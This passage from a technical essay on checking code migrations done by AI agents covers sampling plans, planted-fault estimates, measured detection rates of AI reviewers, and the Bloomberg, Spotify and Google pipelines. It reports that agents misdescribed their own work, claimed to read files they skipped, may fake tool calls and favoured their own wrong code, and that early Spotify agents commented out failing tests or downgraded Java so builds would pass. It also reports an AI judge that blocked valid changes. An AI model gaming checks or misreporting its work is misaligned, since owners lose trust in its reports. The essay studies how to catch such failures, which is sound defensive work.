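Reviewing 261 files would still take roughly 910 hours at 200 lines an hour, since the port added about 700 lines per translated file.

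These calculations also assume that the reader notices every defect in the sample. Dodge and Romig (1941), in *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables*, state this assumption openly for factory inspection, where it may be reasonable for a lamp that is either bright enough or not. Code is harder to judge. If reviewer sensitivity is s, a function drawn at random leads to a reported defect with probability s × p, and the limit becomes

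p = (1 − 0.05^(1/n)) / s.

| Reviewer sensitivity | Functions to read without finding a defect, for "under 1%" | Limit after 299 such functions |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 299 | 1.0% |
| 50% | 598 | 2.0% |
| 25% | 1,197 | 4.0% |

For the Bun files, a sensitivity of 50% raises the sample from 261 to about 524, more than a third of the port.

Even perfect reading of a sample leaves most rare faults undiscovered. Suppose that the port's 19 known regressions lay in 19 different files. A reader of 261 random files would find

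19 × 261 / 1,448 ≈ 3.4

of them on average. There is a 98% chance of finding at least one, so the sample would almost certainly show that the port had defects. But about 15 or 16 would remain. To have a 95% chance of finding all 19, the reader would have to cover 1,445 of the 1,448 files. A sample can help an owner decide whether to accept a migration, but it is a poor way to clean one up.

### Faults that sit close together

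A reviewer might save time by drawing 30 files at random and reading ten functions in each. Those 300 functions provide less evidence than 300 drawn separately. If an agent misunderstood the data format used in one file, most functions in that file may be wrong, while the next file may be entirely correct.

Statisticians express the loss as the design effect,

1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where m is the number of functions read per file and ρ is the correlation between functions in the same file. A correlation of 0 means that a defect in one function tells the reader nothing about its neighbours, and 1 means that the functions in a file are either all defective or all clean. With ten functions per file and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 2.8. The 300 functions then count as about 107, and the limit after a clean sample rises from 1% to about 2.8%. With a correlation of 1 they count as 30,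 and the limit is 9.5%.

A sample with no defects can't be used to estimate the correlation, so the reviewer has to take a figure from earlier migrations or assume a high one. The AICPA is also wary of samples drawn in blocks. An auditor who checks every payment voucher from three days has sampled only three units out of about 250 business days, however many vouchers there were. Drawing functions one at a time avoids the problem, but the reviewer then has to learn the code around each one.

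Some code should be reviewed in full rather than sampled. The AICPA advises auditors to examine every item for which they can't justify the risk of sampling, and to sample only from the rest. In the billing program, a script found an apparently real Rust replacement for 2,214 of the old functions. Suppose that 214 of these handle refunds, payments or logins. The reviewer reads all 214, then reads a random sample of 277 from the other 2,000. If those 277 have no defects, and the reviewer hasn't missed any, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 20 of the 2,000 are defective.

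That makes 491 functions. A simple random sample of the same size would include only about 47 of the 214 risky ones. If five refund functions were wrong, it would include one of them on average.

Stratification means splitting a population into groups and sampling each separately. If the reviewer samples some groups more heavily than others, the overall estimate must weight each group's result by its size. Suppose the reviewer finds three defective functions in a sample of 100 from a module of 500, and none in a sample of 100 from a module of 1,500. The combined sample has a defect rate of 1.5%, but the estimate for the program is 0.75%, because 3% of 500 is 15 defective functions out of 2,000.

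### Accepting or rejecting a batch

Factories have long used samples to decide whether to accept goods. Dodge and Romig (1929), in *A Method of Sampling Inspection*, set out a plan meant to keep out bad batches with as little inspection as possible, and in 1941 they published tables for Bell System telephone equipment. The inspector draws a random sample from a batch and counts the defective pieces. If the count is within a fixed limit, the batch passes. Otherwise, someone inspects every remaining piece and replaces the defective ones.

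The buyer chooses a defect rate that would be unacceptable and the risk of letting such a lot through, called the consumer's risk. Dodge and Romig work through an example with lots of 1,000, an unacceptable rate of 3% and a consumer's risk of 10%. Normal production is 0.45% defective. All of the following plans give the buyer the same protection:

| Sample size | Defects allowed | Chance that a normal lot passes | Average pieces inspected per lot |
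|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0 | 71.3% | 340 |
| 170 | 2 | 95.8% | 205 |
| 325 | 6 | Over 99.9% | 325 |

The plan with the smallest sample is the most expensive, because it sends more than a quarter of normal lots to full inspection. The owner of a migration faces the same trade-off, since a plan that allows no defects in the sample requires checking the fewest functions but will often reject good work.

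In a migration, a lot could be all the code that one group of agents wrote under the same instructions. Dodge and Romig advise against mixing batches made under different conditions. If someone corrects the agents' instructions halfway through, the code written before the correction and the code written after it should be separate lots. Reading all of a failed lot may take too much work, but the owner can send it back to the agents for rework and then draw a new sample.

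The AICPA describes discovery sampling as ordinary sampling with an expected failure rate of zero. It suits faults that should never occur, such as a function that changes an account without checking who is logged in. A sample of 59 items with no failures supports an upper limit of 5% on the failure rate, and a limit of 2% takes 149 items. If the auditor expects a failure rate of 1% and will tolerate 5%, the sample grows from 59 to 93.

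A reviewer can stop a discovery sample at the first defect, because the sample can no longer support the conclusion it was meant to support. If 5% of functions were defective, the reviewer would find the first defect after checking about 20 functions on average, so rejecting a bad migration takes little work. The reviewer must not dismiss that defect as a fluke and restart the count, because anyone who restarts until 299 functions in a row are clean will, given enough code, eventually accept even a bad migration.

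A two-step plan can allow for one defect without this problem, as long as the reviewer fixes the steps in advance. For example:

1. Read 350 functions. Accept the migration if none is defective, and reject it if two or more are.
2. If exactly one is defective, read 164 more. Accept the migration only if all of these are clean.

If 1% of functions are defective, this two-step plan accepts the migration less than 5% of the time, as does the simple plan of checking 299 functions and allowing no defects. But when only one function in 1,000 is defective, the two-step plan accepts 91% of the time, compared with 74% for the simple plan, and the reader checks about 390 functions on average. A single sample that allows one defect would need 473 functions to give the same protection against a 1% defect rate.

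### When one fault should start a search

An agent's mistake is more likely to be repeated than a flaw in a factory lamp, which may affect only that lamp. The agents on a migration usually run on the same model and follow the same guide, so if they misunderstand how to translate a construct, they may do so everywhere it occurs. The evidence for this comes mainly from accounts such as Sumner's, and nobody seems to have measured how strong the effect is.

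The misprinted package name in Bun is a good example. The Zig program replaced the colour markers in a message before inserting any values. The Rust function received the message with the values already inserted, so it also treated parts of those values as markers. The visible error was one extra letter in one command, but any message printed through that function could have had a similar error. Sumner replaced the function with a macro, which can process the markers before the values are inserted.

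The same approach works on code that people wrote. *util* (l0rinc, 2026), a proposed change to Bitcoin Core, describes two required cryptographic calls inside an assertion. A build with assertions switched off would skip both, much like Bun's hot-reloading fault. Bitcoin Core doesn't support such builds, but the discovery led to a check of other calls inside standard assertions and a change to 20 files.

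A full search may take less work than reading a sample. Bun's audit needed only one search command to list every unsafe block, and three causes accounted for two thirds of them. But a text search can't find some patterns. Bun's Rust code checks for reads past the end of a list, which its Zig code didn't do on macOS and Linux. Any such read that the agents copied could now stop the program, and finding these mistakes takes fuzzing or careful reading.

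The AICPA asks auditors to consider why a failure happened, for instance whether someone misunderstood the instructions or was careless. In a migration, a misunderstanding is more worrying because it probably affects other code. The reviewer should find the rule that the agent got wrong, search for every place where it applied, and have the agent fix them all. The reviewer should then draw a fresh sample from the new commit, because the old sample no longer represents the code.

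The possibility of repeated mistakes also affects what to sample. Suppose only five of the 2,214 billing functions use an unusual date calculation, and the agent got all five wrong. A random sample of 299 has only about an even chance of including at least one of them. To improve on this, the reviewer can list the constructs that behave differently in Python and Rust, such as whole-number division, and read a few examples of each. The random sample is still necessary because the reviewer may not know every difference.

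When a mistake is common, the reader's knowledge matters more than the sample size. If 100 of the 2,214 functions contain the same error, a sample of 299 will include about 13 of them. A reader with an independent 50% chance of noticing each one would have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of missing all 13. But if the error arises because Rust divides negative numbers differently, a reader who doesn't know this will probably miss them all. A second reader with different experience may then help more than a larger sample.

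### Planting faults to test the reader

The calculations above need a figure for reviewer sensitivity. The AICPA warns that no sampling method can measure the risk of overlooking an error in an item the auditor has examined. One way to estimate reviewer sensitivity for code is to plant faults and count how many the reviewer finds. *Capture-Recapture Sampling for Estimating Software Error Content* (Duran and Wiorkowski, 1981) credits this method to Mills and shows how to calculate confidence limits for its estimates.

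If the reader finds the same share of real faults as of planted ones, then

total real faults = real faults found × (faults planted / planted faults found).

*Gauging Software Readiness With Defect Tracking* (1997) gives the example of a program with 50 planted faults. Testers find 31 of them, along with 600 real faults. The estimated total is 600 × 50 / 31, or about 967 real faults, so around 367 have not been found.

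The method also works on a sample. Suppose someone plants 40 faults among 299 billing functions, and the reader finds 24 of them, along with 6 real defects. The reader's estimated sensitivity is 60%, so the 299 functions probably contain about 10 real defects, including four the reader missed. If the 299 are a random sample of all 2,214 functions, the estimate for the whole program is about 74 defects.

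These estimates are rough. With only 40 planted faults, the true sensitivity could be anywhere from 43% to 75%, which alone puts the number of defects in the sample between 8 and 14. The small number of real defects adds more uncertainty.

The assumption that planted and real faults are equally hard to find is a bigger problem. Most people would plant small errors such as a changed sign. If the reader catches 80% of the planted errors but only 30% of the agent's omissions, and finds six omissions, the estimated total would be 7.5 when the true number is nearer 20. The estimate is therefore most likely to be too low when the real faults are subtle.

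Planted faults taken from earlier migrations are better than invented ones, and they should include missing steps as well as wrong values. It also helps to calculate sensitivity separately for each kind of fault. Mutation testing tools can produce many faults quickly, but mostly small, local ones.

Whoever plants the faults should do so before the reading starts and keep their locations secret. *Gauging Software Readiness With Defect Tracking* warns that teams sometimes forget to remove planted faults, or introduce new ones while removing them. Planting the faults in a temporary branch avoids both problems, since the owner can delete the branch afterwards.

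Two readers can produce a similar estimate without planted defects. Suppose they read the same functions independently, one finds eight defects, the other finds six, and four are on both lists. The first reader found four of the second's six, which suggests that the first reader catches about two thirds of the defects. The first reader's eight would then be two thirds of the total, which would be about 12. Together the readers have found ten, so about two would remain undetected.

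Biologists developed this method to count animals. They catch, mark and release some, then check how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001) note in *A Comprehensive Evaluation* that few studies of software inspection had compared the method's predictions with the number of defects actually left. Because readers tend to miss the same hard defects, the overlap between their findings is too large and the estimate is too low.

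## Can other AI agents do the reviewing?

Agents can review code that no person has time to read, as in the Bun port, where two agents reviewed each change. An owner can give reviewing agents three jobs, each of which produces something different for a person to check.

| Job | What the agent receives | What it returns | How a person can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the work report with the transcript | The report and the transcript up to that point | A verdict on each claim, with the evidence | Look up the evidence in the transcript |
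| Read the change for defects | The new code, and ideally the old | Comments or an approval | Read the code behind each comment; an approval offers nothing to look up |
| Search for a counterexample | Both programs, ready to run | A test that passes on the old program and fails on the new one | Run the test on both |

In the billing migration, an agent that compares the report with the transcript might find that the last full test run came before the last edit. An agent that reads the code might note that Rust rounds −7/2 to −3. An agent that searches for a counterexample would enter a 7-cent refund in both programs and return the two different results.

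### Comparing a report with its transcript

FaithDetector, which Yang and colleagues built on GPT-6 Astra, does the first job in the table. It receives the full report and the transcript up to that point, but not the user's later complaints. It splits the report into checkable claims, looks for the four kinds of error the researchers had found in SWE-chat, and labels each claim faithful or unfaithful, with evidence and reasons.

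For comparison, the researchers gave the same model the same material and simply asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims. They scored both methods on 2,356 claims from 409 reports.

| | FaithDetector | Plain prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Recall (share of unfaithful claims that it flagged) | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| Precision (share of its flags that were right) | 90.93% | 78.75% |

The percentages imply that 484 of the claims were unfaithful. FaithDetector flagged 421 of them and raised 42 false alarms, while the plain prompt flagged 289 and raised 78.

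In one report that only FaithDetector caught, the agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", but the code loaded more entries only when the user pressed a button. One of the false alarms was about a claim that the command "npm install" had generated a certain file. The transcript showed that the file was absent beforehand and that the installation succeeded. FaithDetector flagged the claim because nobody had checked afterwards that the file existed, but the annotators accepted it because the command normally generates that file. A reviewer can settle an alarm like this by looking for the file.

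These scores measure agreement with the annotators, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their annotations may share errors with the detector. They also excluded claims they could not settle from the records. An agent's report on a migration that ran over several sessions may contain many such claims, particularly if part of the transcript is missing. If an agent has faked a tool call, the detector may accept the fake as evidence.

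FaithDetector judges only what the report claims, even when the transcript is complete and genuine. It could pass a report that never mentions 85 unopened modules. It also can't find a defect that doesn't appear in the transcript, so somebody still has to examine the code.

### How many defects do AI reviewers find?

*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 174 pull requests that had each introduced a known bug. The best set-ups, which used GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, found about a third of the bugs, including nearly half of those rated high-severity and about a quarter of those rated medium.

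Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer, found only 8.1% of the known bugs, although 78.0% of its comments were useful. A team that judged it by its comments might not realize how many bugs it missed.

Newer models that can run code do better, but still miss many errors. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 agent-written Django patches. All 90 had passed the benchmark's original tests, but 55 were classed as wrong after stricter tests and a later check of the labels.

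In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) ran a larger test with 21,800 reviews. They paired wrong implementations with correct ones that the same model had written for the same request. Ten models reviewed each implementation separately, without knowing its author, and could write and run their own tests.

| Reviewer | Study | Wrong code accepted | Correct code rejected |
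|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, high effort | Shen and colleagues | 45% | 6% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, high effort | Shen and colleagues | 51% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Cuadron and Gupta | 77.0% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Cuadron and Gupta | 94.8% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Cuadron and Gupta | 54.9% | 41.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Cuadron and Gupta | 40.4% | 58.4% |

GPT-6 Astra accepted wrong code least often, but it rejected correct code almost as often as wrong code, so its verdicts were almost no help in telling the two apart. Across all ten models, verdicts were right 53% of the time.

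Both studies used mistakes that had already escaped a check, either the benchmark's tests or the author's own. Reviewers would probably catch a larger share of the bugs in untested code. But a migration that passes its whole test suite has also had its easy bugs removed, so these pessimistic figures may be more relevant.

The labels are also open to dispute. Shen and colleagues judged that for 32 of the 55 patches labelled wrong, the written issue may not require the behaviour that the stricter test checks. Some approvals counted as missed defects may therefore have been reasonable. A migration has less of this ambiguity, because the old program shows the correct behaviour.

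An objection from Opus 5.5 is more informative than its approval. Suppose half of all changes are wrong. At the rates Shen and colleagues measured, 91% of the changes it rejects would be wrong, but so would 33% of those it approves. At Cuadron and Gupta's rates, the figures are 75% and 46%, so an approval would lower the chance that a change is wrong by only four percentage points.

Raising Opus from low to medium effort reduced the number of wrong patches it accepted from 37 of 55 to 26, but high effort only reduced it to 25. At high effort, a review cost about 12 cents with Opus and less than a cent with Haiku, which accepted 28 of the wrong patches.

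There is little data on how detection varies with the size of a code change. Cuadron and Gupta used small requests, and the developers' own version of a typical one changed 73 lines. On larger assignments, the reviewer may also skip files, as happened in most OverclaimBench runs. Giving each agent one file or component reduces that risk, but somebody must then check that the components work together.

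Developers at Beko, a manufacturer, resolved 73.8% of automated AI review comments, according to *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026). That rate may reflect how easy the comments were to follow more than how important they were. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) reports that developers acted more often on comments that consisted mostly of code, perhaps because they could copy the solution. Kamalı and colleagues cite research in which reviewers with AI help reported more low-severity issues but not more high-severity ones.

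### Do two reviewers miss the same faults?

An agent that reviews its work in the same conversation still has its earlier reasoning in its context, which may lead it to repeat a wrong conclusion. A reviewer that starts a fresh session with only the code is plausibly less prone to this, but the measured effect is small.

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 samples of Claude Opus 4.6's work (code, tutorials and presentation scripts). The model's F1 score, which combines recall and precision, was 27.1% when it reviewed the samples in the original session and 28.6% in a fresh one, a difference that could be due to chance. When it reviewed them a second time in the original session, it scored 21.7%, significantly worse than in the fresh session.

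A fresh session also doesn't stop a model from favouring its own code. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, each of the three GPT models accepted 68–82% of its own wrong implementations but only 37–52% of other models'. Opus 5.5 accepted 91% of its own and 75% of the others'.

Using a second reviewer helps only as far as the two miss different things. Suppose each misses 40% of the defects. If their misses are independent, both will miss

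0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16,

or 16% of the defects. If their misses have a correlation of ρ, the share becomes

0.16 + 0.24 × ρ,

where 0.24 is 0.4 × 0.6. At a correlation of 0.5 they jointly miss 28%. At a correlation of 1 they miss the same 40%, and the second reviewer adds nothing.

Song's data suggest that ρ is roughly 0.3. In one pair of reviews, Claude in a fresh session found 56 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 in common. Both missed 65, or 43%, whereas independent reviewers with the same detection rates would be expected to both miss 36%. If ρ is 0.3, the two reviewers in the example would both miss 23% of errors.

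The mixed pair found 85 errors, while two Claude reviews found 64. However, two GPT-5.4 reviews did nearly as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer. The evidence is also weak because only ten of the 30 pieces were code, an unaudited program decided which findings matched the planted errors, and Song could not verify the records of the Claude sessions.

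Repeating a review with the same model may add even less. Shen and colleagues had Opus review 20 patches a second time at high effort, and it gave the same verdict every time. The test is too small, though, to rule out that verdicts would change in up to 16% of cases.

Studies of other tasks also find that different companies' models make overlapping errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions were correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. Song cites *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which found that when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on one set of tests. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that errors become more similar as models become more capable, so better reviewers may not be more independent.

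Coding shows a similar pattern. All ten models failed on the first attempt at 16% of Cuadron and Gupta's 280 sequences of programming requests. If their failures had been independent, all ten would be expected to fail on fewer than one sequence. The models were writing code, not reviewing it, but a model that misunderstands a request when writing may also misunderstand it when reviewing.

A second reviewer also adds false alarms. In *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026), adding another model's findings to Claude Haiku 4.5's lowered the F1 score, because the two found mostly the same bugs. In 19 of the 150 code samples, none of the five models tested found anything. But *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) cites a study in which combining several reviews raised F1 by up to 43.67%. That study used another model call to merge the reviews, which may have filtered out some false alarms.

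### Why is a failing test better than an opinion?

To judge a reviewing agent's comment that the refund rounding looks wrong, the reader has to know how Python and Rust divide negative numbers. If the agent instead supplies a test that gives −4 on the old program and −3 on the new one, the reader only has to run it. The result doesn't depend on how confident the agent sounds or whether it generally shares the coding agent's blind spots.

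An agent's test must be run on the old program, because agents often write bad tests. Cuadron and Gupta had four models write test suites from just the description of a request. A correct implementation by the project's developers passed only 30–56% of the suites. In a migration, a script can discard any test that the old program fails.

Comparison with the old program also rules out a common kind of false alarm. Shen and colleagues found that most false alarms in their study concerned behaviour that the official fix shared. Similarly, an agent reviewing a port may object to an old bug that the owner asked to keep. A test of that behaviour would give the same result on both programs, so the reviewer would have no counterexample.

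A failing test also helps a model fix the mistake. When Cuadron and Gupta told two models once which tests had failed, the models fixed about as many mistakes as they did after three rounds of being told only that verification had failed.

Counterexamples can't show some faults, such as new code that is hard to maintain or C source that remains in the repository. For those faults, the reviewing agent has to point to the code, and a person or a script has to check it.

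When an agent finds no counterexample, the strength of that evidence depends on how likely the search was to find one. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the new billing program has a serious difference. If the search would find such a difference 80% of the time, a fruitless search lowers the chance to

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) = 17%.

If a reviewer would find an existing difference only 30% of the time, a search that finds nothing lowers the chance that one exists only from 50% to 41%. The choice of model matters because the Opus 5 verifiers in SWE Refactor Bench broke about twice as many submissions as the others. A report that "no differences were found" should therefore give the model, the time it had, the parts of the program it searched and the inputs it tried.

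### How far should an owner rely on reviewing agents?

The main reason to use agents as reviewers is cost. At 12 cents a review, an owner can have them examine code that no person would otherwise read. At the rates that Shen and colleagues measured, if 16.7% of incoming patches are wrong, a review by Opus at high effort reduces the share of accepted patches that are wrong to 8.8%. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* also cites a study in which models trained to criticise code caught more bugs than people working without help. The models also reported some bugs that didn't exist, but a person working with a model reported fewer of these than the model did alone.

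However, the reviewers in that calculation still accept nearly half of the wrong patches, and Opus accepted more than three quarters in Cuadron and Gupta's harder test. Bun's reviewing agents caught a serious memory fault, but 19 regressions got past the reviews and the tests. Pereira and colleagues conclude that such agents should assist human reviewers rather than decide what to merge.

Approval from several AI reviewers can also be weaker evidence than it seems, because they may make the same mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), a study of models that compare other models' answers, finds that errors are about as correlated between judges from different companies as between judges from the same company. In up to 28% of its comparisons, treating each vote as independent produced a statistically significant difference that disappeared after the researchers allowed for the correlation.

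Agent review is useful for finding faults in a large migration, but it is a poor reason to skip differential testing or a human reading of the riskiest code, because an agent's approval is weak evidence that the code has no faults.

### What must a person still check?

A reviewing agent can report that it read every file when it did not. A script can check this by searching the agent's tool output for lines that appear in only one file, as Smyth and colleagues did. They counted a file as read if one such line appeared, but for code that handles payments or logins, the owner should require nearly all of them. The list of files should come from the repository, and the transcript containing the tool output should come from a system that the agent cannot edit.

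The owner also needs to know what the agent notices in the files it reads, and can test this by planting defects. Before using their own planted defects, Smyth and colleagues confirmed that a model reported each one when it reviewed only the relevant files, and stopped reporting it once they removed the defect. These checks rule out planted defects that are impossible to see and problems that the agent would have reported anyway.

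The test should also include correct code, because an agent that rejects everything will catch every planted defect. An agent that rejects code as indiscriminately as GPT-6 Astra did in Cuadron and Gupta's experiment would appear to catch about 60%. The number of planted defects an agent catches is therefore informative only when compared with the number of correct functions it rejects.

Finally, someone has to confirm that the agents fixed what the review found. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* distinguishes applying a suggested edit, closing a comment thread and showing that the problem is gone. If the finding came with a counterexample, the reviewer runs it on the final commit and adds it to the test suite. Otherwise, a person has to read the repaired code. Leaving this check to the reviewing tool is risky because *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) reports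 that existing tools struggle with defects whose evidence changes over several rounds of comments and revisions.

A repair can also break something else. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) describes reviewing models that damaged working code by tidying up a delicate boundary case. When Cuadron and Gupta gave agents a round of repairs after each failed request, more request sequences ended up correct, but the share in which a previously passing test broke along the way rose by 3 to 9 percentage points. The full test suite and the comparison with the old program therefore have to run again after the last repair.

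## How are migrations across thousands of repositories checked?

Large companies often need to make the same change in thousands of places, such as moving every C++ project to a new build system. Their agents produce thousands of small pull requests instead of one enormous diff, and each goes to the team that owns the code. An owner can often read one carefully in minutes.

An owner who sees one pull request can't tell that 300 others contain the same mistake. Test coverage also varies, so "all tests pass" is strong evidence in one repository and worthless in another that has almost no tests. However, the team running the migration can change a few repositories first and fix any problems before continuing with the rest.

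### Bloomberg's two campaigns

*Hybrid LLM–Deterministic Pipelines for Enterprise-Scale Code Migration at Bloomberg* (Corchero, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two migrations at the financial data company. One moved C++ projects from an in-house build system to CMake, a common public one. The other repackaged Python programs so that each carries its own libraries instead of relying on a shared set. Neither migration had a deadline. A central team generated the pull requests, checked them in batches for obvious mistakes, and sent them to the code's owners.

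The figures cover pull requests opened by the end of April 2026 and show where they stood on 30 June:

| | C++ build system | Python packaging |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate repositories | About 6,700 | About 1,900 |
| Pull requests | 2,039 | 294 |
| Merged | 698 (34.2%) | 31 (10.5%) |
| Rejected | 165 (8.1%) | 64 (21.8%) |
| No decision | 1,176 (57.7%) | 199 (67.7%) |

Owners merged 729 of the 2,333 pull requests and never decided on most of the others. When they did decide, they merged 81% of the C++ changes and 33% of the Python ones.

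Both campaigns put each repository through five stages:

1. **Collect.** Scripts assign the repository to a group with a similar structure and gather the information the model will need.
2. **Prompt.** A template turns that information into instructions. The same information always produces the same prompt.
3. **Execute.** The model does its part of the migration.
4. **Validate.** Scripts check the result against rules based on past failures. If a check fails, the model receives the errors and tries again, up to three times.
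5. **Describe.** The model writes the description of the pull request, including any warnings that remain.

The model did much less in the C++ campaign than in the Python campaign, where it wrote the new configuration and rearranged the files itself. For C++, it read the old build file and extracted the source files, libraries and settings into a structured record, which templates turned into the new build file. When a template had a bug, the team could fix it once for every repository.

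### Shallow and deep validation loops

Corchero and colleagues measure the depth of a validation loop by how far an error can get before a check can catch it. The C++ loop is shallow because three checks run before the pull request opens. A format check catches badly extracted records, the build catches template errors, and unit tests can catch changes in behaviour.

In Python, the name a program imports can differ from the name of the package it needs. For example, a program that imports "yaml" needs the package PyYAML, and one that imports "PIL" needs pillow. If the migration declares the wrong package, the program may still build and display its help text, then fail when the owner deploys it. Someone must then redo the migration from the start.

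To make such errors rarer, the team compared the imports in each program's code with the modules it had loaded in production. If a module appeared in both, the scripts gave the model the version in use. If it appeared only in the code, they left the version unspecified, because the import might belong to a test or to dead code. Corchero and colleagues consider the production records essential but did not compare runs of the pipeline with and without them.

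The difference in depth probably explains part of the gap in merge rates. C++ owners received a build file that already worked, whereas Python owners had to deploy the change to find out whether it worked. One Python developer found the pull request "very useful" but reported that it broke some unit tests, which the pipeline had not run.

Several other differences confound the comparison:

- The C++ projects fell into a few similar groups, while the Python ones spanned 18 categories with many one-off cases.
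- The C++ campaign started earlier, and its merges were still arriving steadily two months after the last pull request.
- A part-time engineer helped with the C++ reviews.
- Owners may see a change to the build system as less risky.
- The campaigns mainly used different models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 for C++ and Claude Opus 4.6 for Python.

With only two campaigns, nobody can separate these effects.

The merge rate also understates what the Python campaign achieved. Owners rejected its pull requests in 51 repositories but later migrated 34 of them themselves, and 14 reused most of the generated changes. More Python repositories migrated after a rejection than through a merged pull request.

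### Why Bloomberg kept the model out of verification

As the models improved, the team let them do more of the work of generating changes. For instance, it relaxed some scripts that had made up for earlier models' unreliable analysis of imports. It never handed a validation rule to a model, because a single missed error could harm hundreds of repositories.

In an early campaign by the team, a model sorted packages into groups and sometimes put the same package in different groups on different runs. This made failures hard to trace, whereas a faulty script fails the same way each time.

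This was an engineering judgement, since the team did not test a model as a verifier. The Python pipeline's seven scripted rules came from mistakes the team had seen repeatedly, so a new kind of mistake could pass all of them.

### Spotify's background agent

Spotify has automated simple maintenance for years. Its *Coding Is No Longer the Constraint* reports more than 2.5 million merged maintenance pull requests, most of which no person reviewed. According to InfoQ's *QCon London 2026* (2026), scripts could finish a migration in under a week for 70% of Spotify's software, but the other 30% had too many special cases. Spotify built a coding agent, Honk, to handle those cases.

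In December 2025, Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* ranked the ways in which Honk can fail, from least to most serious:

1. It produces no pull request, and someone may have to make the change by hand.
2. It produces one that fails in CI, and an engineer has to decide whether the half-working code is worth fixing.
3. It produces one that passes CI but is wrong. Reviewers struggle to spot these among thousands of changes, and a merged one can break production.

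Before Honk opened a pull request, programs called verifiers checked the formatting, built the code and ran the tests. The verifiers started automatically based on the files in the repository, so the agent did not choose which checks to run. If any verifier failed, Honk did not open the pull request.

A language model then acted as a judge, comparing the diff with the original instructions to find work outside them, such as switching off an unreliable test. The judge vetoed about a quarter of several thousand sessions, and the agent corrected its work in half of those, so about one session in eight ended with an unresolved veto. Spotify had not evaluated the judge, so nobody knew how many vetoes were justified or how many bad changes it let through.

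By March 2026, Spotify had removed the judge. InfoQ reports that it was too rigid and blocked valid changes, and that with better models, verification steps in the prompt were enough. The report gives no error rates. It also says that early agents commented out failing tests or downgraded Java to get a build to pass, and a passing build alone would not reveal either change. A script that compares the test lists and Java version before and after the migration would catch both without a judge.

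Honk now pushes its work to a branch, waits for the CI results, and opens a pull request only if everything passes. This should prevent most pull requests that fail CI, but it does little to catch incorrect changes that pass.

Another of Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* posts describes a later migration to replace two datasets that about 1,800 data pipelines read directly. The pipelines used three frameworks. Two were fairly uniform, but their repositories rarely had unit tests that ran during the build, so Honk could not check its work and the pipelines' owners tested the changes by hand. The third framework did have such tests, but teams used it in such different ways that Spotify gave up on writing instructions for it.

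At Bloomberg, the uniform projects were also the ones with good checks. Here the two advantages didn't occur together, so the results could have shown which matters more, but the post doesn't report how many of the 240 automated pull requests owners rejected or ignored. The claimed saving of 10 engineering weeks is the same as the post's estimate for doing the whole migration by hand. The true saving must be smaller, because people still had to test the automated changes and migrate the third framework.

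Honk's output has since grown from 1,000 merged pull requests in three months to 1,000 in 10 days, and review has become the bottleneck. Spotify has responded in part by letting the people who run a migration approve their own pull requests. This saves time, but it can leave the code's owners, who know it best, out of the review.

### Google's many owners in one repository

Google keeps billions of lines of code in a single repository, but different teams own different parts, so a large migration still becomes many separate changes. *Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google* (Ziftci, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes how three developers enlarged 39 kinds of ID number from 32 to 64 bits in twelve months. Google expected some IDs to exceed 2,147,483,647, the largest value a signed 32-bit number can hold.

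The 39 migrations took 595 changes and 93,574 single-character edits (insertions, deletions or replacements), so the average change altered only about 157 characters. Much of the work was finding the right places to edit. An earlier migration of one ID by hand had taken about two years.

The model produced 69% of the edits. Google ran six checks on each file the model changed, cheapest first, and discarded the file's changes at the first failure:

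1. The model returned a complete answer.
2. It changed more than the spacing.
3. The file still parses, and its structure differs from the original.
4. The model, shown both versions, agrees that the change was necessary.
5. The code builds.
6. The regression tests pass.

The fourth check relies on a model's judgment, but the model can only block a change, not approve one on its own. Spotify's judge worked the same way. The model may waste work by blocking a good change, but any bad change it approves must still pass the other checks.

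The old tests would have been little use because a small ID such as 5 fits in both the old and new sizes. The prompt therefore told the model to use IDs above ten billion in the tests. Leaving the tests unchanged would have given weaker evidence that the migration worked, although editing tests is normally a warning sign.

The three developers inspected every change before sending it to the owners, and 306 reviewers in 149 teams took part. Human inspection was necessary. *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* (Nikolov, Codecasa and colleagues, 2025), which describes the same work, reports that engineers usually had to undo some of the model's edits because they were wrong or unnecessary, even though the code had passed its unit tests.

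Google's search for places to change followed references at most five steps from the ID, so it could miss some. To catch those, the developers relied on the owners' tests. For the two largest migrations, which accounted for half of all the edits, they also relied on a slow release to production.

In another Google migration, the model updated 5,359 test files to a newer version of the JUnit test framework in three months. Nikolov and colleagues limited the number of weekly changes so that reviewers could keep up. About 87% of the generated code was committed unchanged, which may reflect good code, light review, or both.

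### Staged rollout

In a staged rollout, engineers install the new version on a small part of a service, called the canary, compare it with the old version, and expand only if the new one does no worse. Google's *Canarying Releases* lists three requirements: a way to deploy to part of the service, a way to judge the result, and a release process that uses that judgement to continue or stop. The two versions should run at the same time, because error rates can change from hour to hour for unrelated reasons.

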